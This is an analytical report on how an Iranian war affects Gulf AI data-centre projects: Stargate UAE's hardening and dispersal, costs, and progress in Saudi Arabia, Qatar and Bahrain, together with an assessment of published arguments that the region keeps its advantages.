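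Spare power and cooling equipment can keep a data centre running if an attack destroys the original equipment or cuts the grid connection, but only if it is far enough from the original to survive the same explosion. The first 200 MW of computers would draw about 240 MW with efficient cooling, and diesel generators would need around 1.4 million litres of fuel a day to supply that, or about 40 tanker loads. Even working generators may not help during a fire. After the first strike in the UAE, firefighters shut off both the grid supply and the backup power.

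Three of Reuters' sources said the redesign included interceptors to shoot down drones and missiles. To protect a data centre, air defences have to succeed nearly every time. If Iran sent ten drones and the defenders had a 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one would get through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With a 99% chance of stopping each drone, it would still be almost 10%. The UAE intercepted most of the weapons in Iran's first attacks, but some drones reached Amazon's data centres. Successful interceptions can also cause damage, as when falling debris started fires at the Habshan gas complex.

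Dispersal also makes the campus harder to defend with interceptors. A short-range system that protects everything within 10 km could cover the original campus, which would be less than 6 km across if it were circular. Sixteen sites far apart might each need their own system, crew and missiles. The UAE could leave some sites without their own defences and rely on Iran having too many targets, but the companies renting those sites might not accept that.

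Jamming, the cheapest form of air defence, drowns out the satellite signals that many drones use to navigate. It does not affect a weapon that navigates only by measuring its own movements, as many ballistic missiles do. Some drones switch to that method when they lose the signal and gradually drift off course. A drone that lands 500 metres off target would miss a particular generator but could still hit something else on a campus several kilometres wide. Jamming would therefore protect small, scattered sites better than one large one. It can also disrupt navigation for nearby aircraft and ships.

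### Power lines, transformers and cooling equipment

Even a data centre inside a mountain depends on equipment outside. Its electricity arrives through overhead lines or buried cables and passes through transformers, which reduce the voltage to a level the building can use. The cooling system has to release the computers' heat outdoors, so owners cannot bury the equipment that does this without leaving large openings for air.

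This equipment covers a large area and is easy to recognise. Epoch AI labels substations, power plants, backup generators and cooling equipment separately on its satellite images of data centres. Anyone with access to similar images, including the IRGC, can do the same.

Transformers are especially vulnerable. Many contain thousands of litres of oil, so a fragment that pierces the casing can start a fire and ruin a machine that takes years to replace. A small drone may be enough to do that, whereas breaching a hardened server hall would take a large missile. Ukraine has built concrete shelters around some of its transformers for this reason. The shelters protect well against fragments and small drones but much less well against a direct missile strike.

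Cooling fails faster than most other systems because the computers produce so much heat. If reserve water can warm by 10°C before it is too hot to use, a 100 MW building would use up a 1,000-tonne tank in seven minutes. An hour's reserve would take about 8,600 tonnes, more than three Olympic swimming pools. Operators would normally have time to shut the computers down safely, so an attack on the cooling equipment could stop the site for months without destroying any chips.

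According to a secondary report on Aigazine, a small technology site, Stargate UAE has its own power generation beside the computers. If that is right, the first phase depends less on long power lines, but its power station and fuel supply also need protection. Dispersing the computers would mean protecting a power supply at every site, because each would need its own grid connection or generators.

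The most useful protection may therefore be spare transformers and chillers stored off site. They could shorten an outage from years to weeks, though they would not prevent one.

### Why training is harder to split than serving users

The main technical argument for one big campus is that chips training the same model have to exchange data constantly. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among a group of chips, which pass partial results to each other many times during each training step. Many such groups work on different text. At the end of each step, they combine their updates to the model, so every group starts the next step with the same version.

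Distance most slows communication between chips in the same group. A signal takes about one microsecond to reach a chip 100 metres away and return, but two milliseconds to travel the roughly 200 km from Abu Dhabi to Fujairah and back. If the chips had to wait for each other 10,000 times in one step, the delays would add a hundredth of a second within a building and 20 seconds between the two cities. Engineers therefore keep each group of chips close together.

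Different groups can be further apart because they exchange data much less often, but they need a very fast connection. For a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, each site might have to send 2 terabytes at the end of each step. A link of 10 terabits per second would carry that in 1.6 seconds. If the calculation for each step took ten seconds, training would take 16% longer, unless the chips could start the next calculation while the data was still moving. At 100 gigabits per second, the transfer would take 160 seconds and the chips would be idle most of the time.

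Companies and researchers have found ways to reduce the problem. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres at once. Researchers have also developed methods in which sites combine their results only once every few hundred training steps, though the model may learn a little less from the same amount of computing. The UAE could afford fast fibre links between its sites, but it would have more cables to protect, and cutting one could interrupt a training run. Keeping all the chips in one place would avoid that risk.

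Serving users is much easier to divide among sites. One rack, or a few racks close together, can usually hold a whole model and answer a request without using other sites. Software sends each request to a site with free capacity, and if that site fails, it sends later requests elsewhere. Somebody in Mumbai already waits at least 20 milliseconds for the signal to travel, so an extra two within the UAE makes no difference to them.

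The UAE planned the campus mainly for inference, which means running AI models to answer users' requests. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a statement on the UAE president's website, lists "low latency inferencing", or fast responses, among the campus's services. The American plan also emphasised serving customers within 3,200 km. The campus was also supposed to have several tenants. G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD and others in October 2025, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Competing companies don't need to connect their chips, so each could have its own site without losing speed.

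Dispersing the campus would therefore reduce the UAE's computing performance only slightly. If the first gigawatt stays together, it will be big enough for very large training runs, and the other 4 GW can serve users from several sites.

The practical difficulties of building several smaller sites could be greater. A single campus needs one set of roads, guards, maintenance crews and spare parts, and one group of officials can approve it. Other emirates have their own land authorities, and experienced engineers are already scarce. Smaller sites can also be slow to build. Epoch AI reports that a similar data centre in Ajman, north of Dubai, is more than a year late.

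### What hardening would add to the price

The only published estimate of the cost of protection comes from Integrated Security Systems, the supplier of blast-proof panels. It told Fattah and colleagues that features such as perimeter walls or protection for servers could add about 5–7% to the cost of a data centre. The company has an interest in making protection sound affordable, and Fattah and colleagues do not specify whether "cost" includes the chips.

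This makes a large difference for AI data centres, because the chips usually cost more than everything else combined. The table assumes that the building and its power and cooling equipment account for a third of Stargate UAE's $30 billion price, and that the full campus has the same price per gigawatt.

| What the 5–7% applies to | Cost before hardening | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| All of Stargate UAE, including chips | $30 billion | $1.5–2.1 billion |
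| Stargate UAE without the chips | $10 billion | $0.5–0.7 billion |
| All 5 GW, including chips | $150 billion | $7.5–10.5 billion |
| All 5 GW without the chips | $50 billion | $2.5–3.5 billion |

The lower figures are more plausible. The amount of concrete a building needs depends on its size, not on the price of the chips inside. On that basis, hardening would add only about 2% to the full price of Stargate UAE. If the percentage covers only the walls and roof, without the power and cooling equipment, the cost would be lower still. The walls should also outlast several generations of chips.

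The estimate includes perimeter walls, which help against truck bombs but not drones. It leaves out burial and air defence, the two measures that would best protect the campus from missiles, and nobody has published a price for either. Tunnelling into a mountain costs far more than putting up a steel building in the desert, and a single Patriot air defence battery with its missiles costs around $1 billion. Abu Dhabi would probably pay for air defence from its military budget, so the cost might never appear in the campus's accounts.

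The delay caused by a redesign could cost more than the concrete. If Stargate UAE's $30 billion price is spread over five years, each month the project sits idle after the owners have bought the chips costs about $500 million. Five or six weeks of delay would then cost as much as the hardening in the table's second row. The UAE can avoid most of this loss by finishing the first phase with modest protection and redesigning only the later sites, for which it has probably not yet bought any chips. Reuters' sources described this approach.

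### The first 200 MW and the Stargate name

The opening date has slipped slightly. OpenAI's original announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, said only that the first 200 MW should start in 2026. According to The National, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, promised in December 2025 that it would open in the third quarter of 2026, and more than 5,000 people were then working on the site. By June 2026 the target was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In early September Khazna told Fattah and colleagues that the opening "remains on track" for the fourth quarter, but did not mention that this was later than Al Mubarak's date.

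A delay of about three months is small for a project this size, especially with the country under attack and the main shipping route closed. The war probably contributed, but large data centres often open late in peacetime too.

No opening had been publicly reported by early December. On 26 October EconoTimes wrote that G42 still expected to start in 2026 but had not given a date. Epoch AI, which updated its page on 23 November, listed the site as under construction with no working capacity and projected that both buildings would be running in December. The page is weak evidence of the site's actual condition, because Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old and it had based its projection on the pace of construction before the war.

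OpenAI's models were already running in the UAE by then. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November. One is for a government system that helps officials check applications against the emirate's rules. The system uses chips in data centres inside the UAE, and a pilot is already handling food imports. These chips may well be in one of the country's older data centres, so the pilot does not show that the campus has opened.

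The first phase of the campus is reportedly no longer called Stargate. Fattah and colleagues also found that OpenAI had withdrawn from other Stargate sites abroad and no longer used the name for newer projects. The change could mean that OpenAI is less committed to the campus, or only that it is dropping the brand. The November agreements make the second explanation more likely, because one of them commits OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to work together for five years. However, that agreement covers selling and adapting OpenAI's models in the UAE, which OpenAI could do with far less than a gigawatt.

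The rest of Stargate UAE will take longer. According to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), G42 expected in October 2025 to complete the full gigawatt in five phases over three years. That would be late 2028, but Varghese wrote in *New update on Stargate UAE* that the full timetable was still unconfirmed. Epoch AI expects completion sooner, in January 2028, but assumes that work on eight more buildings would start soon after its last satellite image. It also expects the finished gigawatt to have eight times the computing power of the first 200 MW while using five times the electricity, presumably because the later buildings would get newer chips. If those buildings are delayed, the UAE will lose rent in the meantime but may be able to fill them with better chips.

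## Projects in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain since the war began

Bahrain has lost its only American cloud region to the war. No public evidence shows that Iran hit a data centre in Saudi Arabia or Qatar, and both countries announced new projects while the fighting continued. But most reports of progress come from the companies themselves. The gigawatt-scale site that Qatar agreed to finance in November is in England.

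| Project | Position in February 2026 | Position in early December 2026 | Evidence for the latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Target of 1.9 GW by 2030 | Target of 3 GW by 2030 | Company only |
| AWS region, Saudi Arabia | Due in 2026 | Due in December | Company only |
| Microsoft region, Saudi Arabia | Due in the fourth quarter | Promised for November, still "coming soon" on 28 November | Company, and a check of its public list |
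| Qai and Brookfield | $20 billion venture announced | £2.5 billion pledged to a site in England | Company announcement |
| Qai's chips in Qatar | No figure announced | Installation under way | Company only |
| AWS region, Bahrain | Running | Out of service | AWS, customers' records and satellite images |

### Saudi Arabia

In February Humain was preparing its first sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, with up to 100 MW due by the middle of the year. In September it told Fattah and colleagues that its building programme was on track despite the war, but this was the company's own assessment, and it gave no figure for working capacity.

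Humain then raised its 2030 target from 1.9 GW to 3 GW, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). To reach 3 GW, it would have to open nearly 60 MW of capacity a month from November 2026 to the end of 2030. The communications ministry counted 467 MW in the whole kingdom in early 2026.

The clearest progress since February is in financing. Aramco, the national oil company, has bought 49% of Humain and will put in about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing equipment and other digital assets. The PIF keeps the other 51%. Aramco also plans to use Humain's data centres to run AI in its industrial operations. Hancock (2026) wrote in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that Humain could struggle to secure customers, and Aramco's plan should help with this.

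On 8 November Humain signed two loans worth up to $667 million with the state's National Infrastructure Fund, known as Infra. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes a smaller loan of up to $293 million for the chips in about 25 MW of computing, less than 1% of the 2030 target, and a larger one of up to $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve 1 GW. The two sides had signed a non-binding plan for about $1.2 billion of loans in January, before the war, and just over half of that is now under firm agreements.

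Nexithon Technologies interprets the larger loan as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. The loan is also a cheap way to prepare for growth, because it is about 1% of the $40 billion midpoint of Soliman's estimate for a gigawatt of AI computing, and a substation lasts for decades. If the war gets worse, Humain can postpone buying the chips and still have the connection.

Humain's planned $2.5 billion fund would help finance 250 MW of data centres, built with the Saudi company Al Moammar Information Systems. The capacity could eventually reach 1 GW, according to people familiar with the plan cited in the business newspaper الاقتصادية's *"هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026). Humain first needed approval from the Saudi market regulator, which would take two to three months from early September, according to InternetUA's *Компанія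 із Саудівської Аравії залучить понад $2 млрд на розбудову інфраструктури ШІ* (2026). Humain was therefore unlikely to start raising the money before November.

The share purchase, the loans and the fund add up to about $5.8 billion. Humain's earlier estimate of $77 billion for 6.6 GW implies about $35 billion for 3 GW, so Humain has arranged or planned about a sixth of what it needs. The Saudi state controls Aramco and Infra, so their $3.3 billion is little evidence that foreign investors would accept the risk.

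Unlike G42, Humain still needs American licences for advanced chips. The 25 MW covered by the Infra loan would hold about 14,000 of the 35,000 chips that Washington approved in 2025, so licences do not limit this stage. They could limit the much larger purchases that 3 GW would require.

### The new Saudi cloud regions

AWS said at a Riyadh technology conference on 31 August that its first Saudi cloud region was on track to open in December, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). Amazon has also promised 50 MW by 2028 in a separate project with Humain. Madhavi Reddy, who runs AWS in the Middle East, put the company's total Saudi investment at more than $10.3 billion, including $5.3 billion for the cloud region, according to الاقتصادية's *"أمازون ويب" تستثمر 10.3 مليار دولار في السعودية .. ومنطقة سحابية في ديسمبر*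 (2026). The other $5 billion matches the sum AWS and Humain announced in May 2025, so the total is probably not new money, but it suggests that Amazon has kept its pre-war plans.

Microsoft had finished construction at its three Saudi sites by December 2024, more than a year before the war (Microsoft, 2024), so the war cannot explain most of the wait for its cloud region there to open. In February 2026 the company said customers could use the region from the fourth quarter, and on 31 August it narrowed this to November (Microsoft, 2026).

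Microsoft's Saudi cloud region was apparently not open by 28 November. The company's public list still marked it "coming soon" that day, according to *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026), a check of Saudi cloud regions by the software company آيفينيكس. Cloud companies often update such lists only on opening day, so this does not prove a delay. But no public report of an opening had appeared by early December, so Microsoft seems to have missed its planned opening date, if only by a little.

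Saudi customers can already use Google's region in Dammam, which opened in 2023, or Oracle's regions in Jeddah and Riyadh, which are about 850 km apart. A Saudi bank can therefore keep copies of its data in both Oracle regions without sending any of it abroad. AWS customers in Bahrain and the UAE did not have this option. The new AWS and Microsoft regions will each have three availability zones, but neither company has a second Saudi region for backups.

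### The case for the Red Sea coast

Of the three countries, only Saudi Arabia can build far from Iran. The table shows approximate distances to the nearest Iranian territory, with flight times for a drone at 185 km/h and a cruise missile at 800 km/h. Iran may launch from further inland, which would make these times longer.

| Location | Distance from Iran | Drone flight | Cruise missile flight |
|---|---|---|---|
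| Bahrain | 200 km | 1.1 hours | 15 minutes |
| Dammam | 220 km | 1.2 hours | 17 minutes |
| Abu Dhabi | 240 km | 1.3 hours | 18 minutes |
| Doha | 250 km | 1.4 hours | 19 minutes |
| Riyadh | 600 km | 3.2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Oxagon | 1,200 km | 6.5 hours | 90 minutes |

A longer flight gives the defenders more chances to shoot. If Iran sends ten drones and each line of defence stops 80% of those that reach it, the chance that at least one gets through is about 89% with one line and about 8% with three lines that work independently. A drone flying from Iran to Oxagon would have to cross much of Iraq or Saudi Arabia, so there is room for several lines. Bahrain has less room for them because there is little but water around it.

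Moving west would reduce the danger from Iran considerably, but Oxagon is still within Iran's range. Iranian missiles have repeatedly hit Israel, roughly 1,000 km from Iran. The Houthis in Yemen also threaten the Red Sea coast. They hit an oil depot in Jeddah in 2022 and have since attacked the Israeli port of Eilat, which is further from Yemen than Oxagon is.

The Red Sea also has commercial advantages. Ships from Europe can deliver transformers and chillers through the Suez Canal without passing Hormuz or Yemen. The minimum round trip for data between Oxagon and Frankfurt is about 34 milliseconds, compared with 50 from Dubai. Between Oxagon and Mumbai it is about 39 milliseconds, nearly twice as long as from Abu Dhabi. Oxagon would therefore suit European customers better than Indian ones, although most AI services would work well enough from either the Red Sea or the Gulf.

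DataVolt's planned 1.5 GW site is the main attempt to use this location, but its first phase was not due until 2028. Most of the Saudi capacity due sooner is closer to Iran. Microsoft's new region is in Dammam, about 60 km from the Amazon sites in Bahrain that Iran hit in July, and Humain chose Dammam for one of its first two sites. Companies have good reason to build near the oil industry and Aramco's headquarters in neighbouring Dhahran. Aramco may want more computing on that coast now that it owns almost half of Humain.

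### Qatar

Qatar had about 100 MW of data centre capacity installed or under construction at the end of 2024, and its AI company, Qai, was less than three months old when the war began. Brookfield confirmed its $20 billion venture with Qai a week after the first strikes. CSIS took this as a sign that long-term state investors were not withdrawing from the region.

The venture's spending since then only partly supports that view. In November Brookfield and Qai agreed to invest £2.5 billion (about $3.3 billion) in a data centre at Drax, a power station in northern England, according to 东方财富网's *布鲁克菲尔德与卡塔尔国家人工智能公司Qai将向Drax的数据中心投资25亿英镑* (2026). MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026) reported that the site is to have more than 1 GW of capacity. The investment is about a sixth of the venture's money, and the planned capacity is roughly ten times Qatar's data centre capacity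 in 2024.

The war may not be the reason for this choice. The venture always included projects abroad, and The Peninsula's *Qai builds strong global AI partnerships through major UK data centre project* (2026) presents Drax as part of Qai's international strategy. But cheap power cannot have been the attraction, because British industrial electricity is among the most expensive in the world. A site beside a large power station, close to European customers and out of Iran's reach, was evidently worth the extra cost.

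Projects in Qatar itself look much smaller. Qai said in October that it was installing advanced AI chips with the local operator Meeza, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). The claim comes only from the companies. One Meeza contract, which gives an idea of the usual scale, is worth 444 million riyals (about $122 million) and covers 3.6 MW, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal*.

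Brookfield is strengthening its ties with Qatar, but mainly in finance. It plans an office in Doha centred on its lending business, according to 簡's *Brookfield卡達設辦公室 海灣基礎建設投資掀新局* (2026). On 21 November, Brookfield's parent company and the Qatar Investment Authority signed a memorandum to explore investments in critical industries (The Peninsula, *QIA, Brookfield Corporation announce initiative to explore investments in critical industries*, 2026), but such a memorandum does not oblige either side to build anything.

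The damage to Qatar's gas industry has left the Qatar Investment Authority, which owns Qai, with less new income to invest. 簡 estimates that the March attacks on Ras Laffan caused a loss of $20 billion, as much as the entire Qai venture, and that repairs will take three years. The authority manages roughly $500 billion and could still pay its share of the venture.

The damage also leaves Qatar with gas it cannot export. Before the war, the country could liquefy about 77 million tonnes a year, and it has lost 17% of that capacity, or 13 million tonnes. Efficient power stations could turn that much gas into more than 10 GW of continuous electricity, over twice what the planned Abu Dhabi campus needs. Qatar could use the electricity to run data centres and sell computing abroad over data cables, without needing tankers.

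However, Qatar would have to act quickly to use this gas. A new power station and a large data centre would take about three years to build, by which time the export plants should be working again and Qatar could sell the gas abroad at world prices. Qatar will still have plenty of gas for data centres after the repairs, whereas the UAE already imports some of its gas from Qatar. Qatar's main problem is a lack of foreign tenants, and it does not have the UAE's exemption from American chip licences.

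### Bahrain

Bahrain, the first Gulf state to attract a hyperscaler, has lost the most. Its AWS region served most of the government in February. By September the region was effectively offline, Haranas reports, and customers had lost any data held only there. AWS has promised an update in early 2027 but has not committed to rebuilding.

Amazon can easily afford to rebuild. It planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure worldwide in 2026, and even the $5.3 billion for its new Saudi region is only 2.4% of that. Deciding whether to put new equipment in the same place is harder. Iran attacked the Bahraini sites in July even though they were already out of service, so it might well attack a rebuilt region. Bahrain's main island is only about 50 km long, which leaves little room to spread out the zones.

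AWS's new Saudi region also weakens the case for rebuilding in Bahrain. Saudi Arabia is a much larger market, and a causeway of about 25 km connects the two countries. AWS could serve many Bahraini customers from the Saudi region with hardly any extra delay. AWS still has some reason to return, because Bahrain's government was a loyal customer and some local data may have to stay in the country.

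The government does not appear to have published a plan for rebuilding the region or replacing AWS. It may continue to run public services under its policy of renting computing before buying machines. In mid-April it reported 900 online services, which suggests that it had moved its most important systems out of the AWS region, though the count is the government's own.

Bahrain's prospects of selling cloud services to other countries are worse. No other American hyperscaler has a region there. In September Microsoft announced that it would spend more than $10 billion in the Middle East by 2030, including running costs as well as construction. TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026) lists Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE as recipients, but not Bahrain.

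Bahrain's 2018 law set terms for holding foreign data in Bahrain. Bahrain now needs another country to hold its own data on the same terms, which may be more useful to it than hosting foreign data. Saudi Arabia would be the most convenient host, but a country in Europe would be safer.

### How the three countries compare

| | Saudi Arabia | Qatar | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from Iran | 220 km at Dammam, 1,200 km at Oxagon | 250 km at Doha | 200 km |
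| Wealth | Large funds, but tighter state spending | Very large savings for a small population, but less gas income | Low reserves |
| Dependence on Hormuz | Partial, with a pipeline and ports on the Red Sea | Complete for gas exports | Complete for oil exports |
| Reliance on one foreign company | Low, with several cloud companies | High for new AI projects (Brookfield), lower for cloud services | Very high (AWS) |

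Bahrain's reliance on Amazon explains better than distance why it lost its cloud region and Qatar did not. Amazon is the only cloud company whose Gulf sites Iran is reported to have hit. Doha is only about 50 km further from Iran than Bahrain is, and Google's region in Dammam is almost as close as Bahrain, yet no public report says that Iran has hit it. But Iran has also threatened Microsoft and Google. If it had attacked Microsoft first, Qatar, where Microsoft has a region, might have suffered more than Bahrain.

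A second cloud company would have protected Bahrain against the campaign Iran actually carried out. It would protect Bahrain less against an enemy willing to attack any American company, because both suppliers would be easy to reach on one small island. Saudi Arabia can put a second supplier on another coast, but Qatar and Bahrain have to keep a backup abroad. If a foreign company left, Qatar, which is richer, could pay for a replacement at home, while Bahrain probably has to wait for Amazon's decision.

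## The argument that the Gulf keeps its advantages

Justin Alexander makes the most detailed case that the Gulf can still become a centre for AI. He finished a draft of his Baker Institute working paper in late February 2026, days before the war, and published it in April with a new final section on the fighting. He concedes that the war complicates his case but still concludes that the region is "well-positioned to become a major hub".

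### Seven advantages

Alexander calls the Gulf's seven advantages "enablers" and argues that they reinforce one another. For example, state money pays for power plants, cheap power attracts American companies, and ties with those companies help Gulf governments obtain American chips. He puts leadership first because he thinks the other six would not have made the region so prominent without it.

| Enabler | Alexander's argument | Position in December 2026 |
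|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Rulers can decide quickly and plan for decades | Leaders still publicly committed |
| Capital | Large savings to invest at home and abroad | Lower oil and gas income, but funds still investing |
| Energy | Cheap, reliable power that can expand fast | Little change in published tariffs; damage to gas plants |
| Talent | Open migration and long-term visas | Recruitment probably harder in the spring; no good figures since |
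| Geography | Short cable routes to Asia, Africa and Europe | Same distances, but threats to cables and stalled construction |
| Business conditions | Low taxes, full foreign ownership in many fields, little bureaucracy | Same rules, but higher costs for insurance and protection |
| Partnerships | Access to American chips, with ties to many other countries | Easier chip access for the UAE; licences still necessary elsewhere |

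Business conditions in the Gulf have improved fairly recently. For most of the twentieth century, foreigners could own only a minority of a Gulf company. In the Swiss business school IMD's 2025 competitiveness ranking, the UAE came fifth out of 69 economies and Qatar ninth. Alexander adds that centralised governments can combine records from many departments more easily than the United States can, which helps them build AI services.

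These advantages help the Gulf states invest in AI companies, use AI, and run data centres for foreign customers. Gulf funds can own shares in OpenAI, and Gulf ministries can use its models, without any new data centres in the region. Iran's attacks mainly threaten the data centres. Alexander's conclusion that the Gulf will remain prominent in AI is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it will house much of the world's computing.

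### Economies that rely on migrants

Alexander also argues that AI suits the Gulf because most of its private-sector workers are migrants, from 78% in Oman to 99% in Qatar. An American office worker replaced by AI may need support and can vote against the government, whereas a migrant who loses a job in the Gulf usually has to leave. Some governments would welcome these departures. Kuwait, for example, wants to reduce migrants from 70% of its population to 30%.

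Citizens would need more help. Many have clerical government jobs that AI could take over fairly easily. Alexander expects the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait to be able to afford generous payments to citizens who lose their jobs, because these countries have a lot of wealth per citizen. Saudi Arabia, Oman and Bahrain have less, so they depend more on retraining.

He accepts that the change would be painful for the migrants and would reduce spending in the local economy. It could also conflict with another of his enablers, since the Gulf needs foreign engineers to trust that they can build a life there. Long-term visas that do not depend on a job help, but only for the people who qualify.

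Some evidence suggests that AI already saves money. Saudi Aramco reported $1.8 billion of value from AI in 2024, mostly a year or more before the large data centre plans, though Alexander advises some scepticism about such company figures. This evidence supports using AI in the Gulf much more than it supports running it in data centres there. A ministry can replace clerks with a model that runs in Europe, unless the law requires its data to stay in the country.

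### The three threats in the paper

Alexander's section on the war covers attacks, lost confidence and tighter capital. He accepts that data centres are easy to find from the air and that an attacker can stop one by damaging its power, cooling or cables. But he describes only one of the March strikes as a direct hit, whereas AWS confirmed direct hits on two sites in the UAE.

He proposes anti-drone defences, stronger or underground buildings, and sites further from Iran. He suggests that protection may become a standard cost of data centres everywhere, because anyone can attack a building with a simple drone. If so, the cost would hardly make the Gulf less competitive. But the most expensive measures seem unlikely to become standard, since a developer in Texas may pay for protection against a small drone but has no reason to buy missile interceptors.

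On capital, he made rough forecasts in March of large deficits in Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain. He thought the wealthier states could keep investing because their savings were far larger than any likely loss of income. The funds' record year supports his view so far, but it is little evidence about Bahrain, which has no comparable savings.

Confidence is the hardest of the three to restore with money. Foreign investors and skilled migrants both came to the Gulf partly because it seemed safe, and Alexander expects their confidence to depend above all on how the war ends. He thinks it "could return quickly" if the two sides reach a credible agreement or broadly accept that the war was too damaging to repeat. He expects lasting damage if Iran becomes seriously unstable, or if the United States or Israel seems likely to bomb Iranian nuclear and missile sites again from time to time. The Gulf states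 would then face a constant risk of retaliation, and shipping and insurance would remain expensive.

### How the argument has held up since April

The ceasefire was already in trouble when the paper came out. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) reported on 23 April that Trump had extended it, but that Iran's lead negotiator called reopening the Strait of Hormuz "impossible" because of the American naval blockade. The June interim deal broke down within three weeks, and the August truce lasted until around the start of September. In early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes.

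This is much closer to Alexander's pessimistic scenario than to his optimistic one. Each failed truce gives investors less reason to trust the next, though a defender of the paper could reply that the war has not ended, so nobody can yet know how quickly confidence would return afterwards. In the earlier example, a $1 billion site would be worth $1.2 billion in peace and $700 million if attacks continued, so building it immediately would at least break even only if the chance of peace were 60% or higher. After two agreements had collapsed in one summer, an outside investor would need strong new evidence to assume odds that good.

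Even a lasting peace might not restore confidence as fast as Alexander hopes. Mehdi Paryavi of the International Data Center Authority told Computer Weekly that "the perception of uncertainty always outlives the fact that stability has been restored". Alexander cites the Emirati commentator Sultan Al Qassemi, who points to the UAE's strong recoveries from the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. But those crises also hurt the Gulf's competitors. The pandemic gave investors little reason to move from Dubai to Singapore because it affected both cities, whereas Iran's missiles threaten only Dubai.

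The July strikes also made the threat of attack more serious than it looked in April, because Iran said it used cruise missiles instead of drones and it hit sites that were already out of service.

The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus supports one part of his argument and weakens another. The UAE is still building, as he expected, and is considering underground sites, as he suggested. But the officials who know most about the danger are preparing for more attacks. They may not expect the war to continue, since a careful government might protect a $30 billion project against even a small risk. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat now at the Middle East Institute, told Reuters that such protection was "vitally necessary" and called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had sold themselves as safe havens, according to The Straits Times.

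Alexander wrote that Washington might ease restrictions on exports of American chips to maintain its relations with the Gulf, and in July it did so for the UAE.

### What the lack of cancellations means

In April, Alexander found no announcement that an AI project in the Gulf had been cancelled because of the war, and there still seems to be none in December. G42 and Microsoft's data centre in Kenya fell through, but it was outside the region and already in doubt before the war.

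Cancellations are a poor measure of the damage, though. A developer that has not promised an opening date can delay for years without cancelling anything, and 4 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus had no opening dates. According to the research firm DC Byte, cited by Semafor, about 2 GW of data centre capacity was under development in the Gulf. The plans for the Abu Dhabi campus and Humain alone came to 11.6 GW, so most of the capacity the war could have stopped was not yet under development.

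Governments also have a strong reason not to announce a cancellation, because Iran could advertise it as a success. A project that has not been cancelled may still be out of use. Amazon has not cancelled AWS's Bahrain region, but customers cannot use it and there is no date for reopening.

New contracts and working capacity are better measures, and they are mixed. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reported that Humain and Nvidia announced plans in October for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW of computing in Saudi Arabia, starting in the fourth quarter. They made this plan during the war, but it covers only about 4% of the 1.9 GW that Humain originally planned for 2030, and most of the installation would start in mid-2027. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE had not publicly opened by early December.

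### The claim that the fundamentals are unchanged

Mohammed Soliman's May article for the Middle East Institute goes further than Alexander's paper. Soliman argues that the Gulf's capital, energy and geography make it attractive, and that Iran's attacks changed none of them. He allows that the energy advantage could be lost if a much wider exchange of strikes on power plants left Gulf states unable to generate cheap electricity for some time.

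He also argues that threats can make a country invest more in an important industry. Ukraine expanded its arms industry under Russian attack. South Korea began a state-led industrial programme after the United States announced a partial troop withdrawal in 1969, and Taiwan built the world's leading chip industry despite China's threats. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology.

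These examples explain why Gulf governments would persist, but they are weaker evidence that foreign tenants would. Ukraine's arms industry sells mainly at home, where the war increases demand. Taiwan's factories have skills that buyers cannot easily find elsewhere. An American company can run an AI model in many more places, and a Gulf data centre would use the same Nvidia chips as one in Texas.

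Soliman's figures on air defence are more relevant. By 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, of which 403, or about 5%, got through. He concludes that defending data centres is "eminently feasible". In early March, though, three drones disabled most of one AWS region and damaged another. A 95% success rate is impressive for national air defence but may not satisfy a tenant with billions of dollars' worth of chips in one building.

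Soliman is more cautious about the American cloud companies than his main claim suggests. He wrote that some were waiting to see what happened, and that much would depend on whether Washington and Tehran reached a lasting agreement. He also advised Gulf states not to concentrate gigawatts of computing in one place. Four months later, news emerged that the UAE might disperse its campus. Soliman therefore accepts much of Alexander's condition, though he describes the fundamentals as unchanged.

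Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI takes a similar but more guarded position in the institute's *Iran and the Middle East*. He says the incentives behind the Gulf's data centres "remain for now" and that the states are unlikely to abandon their AI plans completely.

### American opposition to data centres

Many Americans do not want data centres near their homes, which could give the Gulf new customers. AGSI cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months, with majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed.

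One reason is the price of electricity. When a large data centre joins an American grid that is short of power, households may pay more. Alexander cites a Carnegie Mellon University estimate that data centres could raise prices by 8% nationally and by as much as 25% where most of them are. In the Gulf, governments set household prices, so a new data centre does not raise them directly, and residents have little opportunity to protest.

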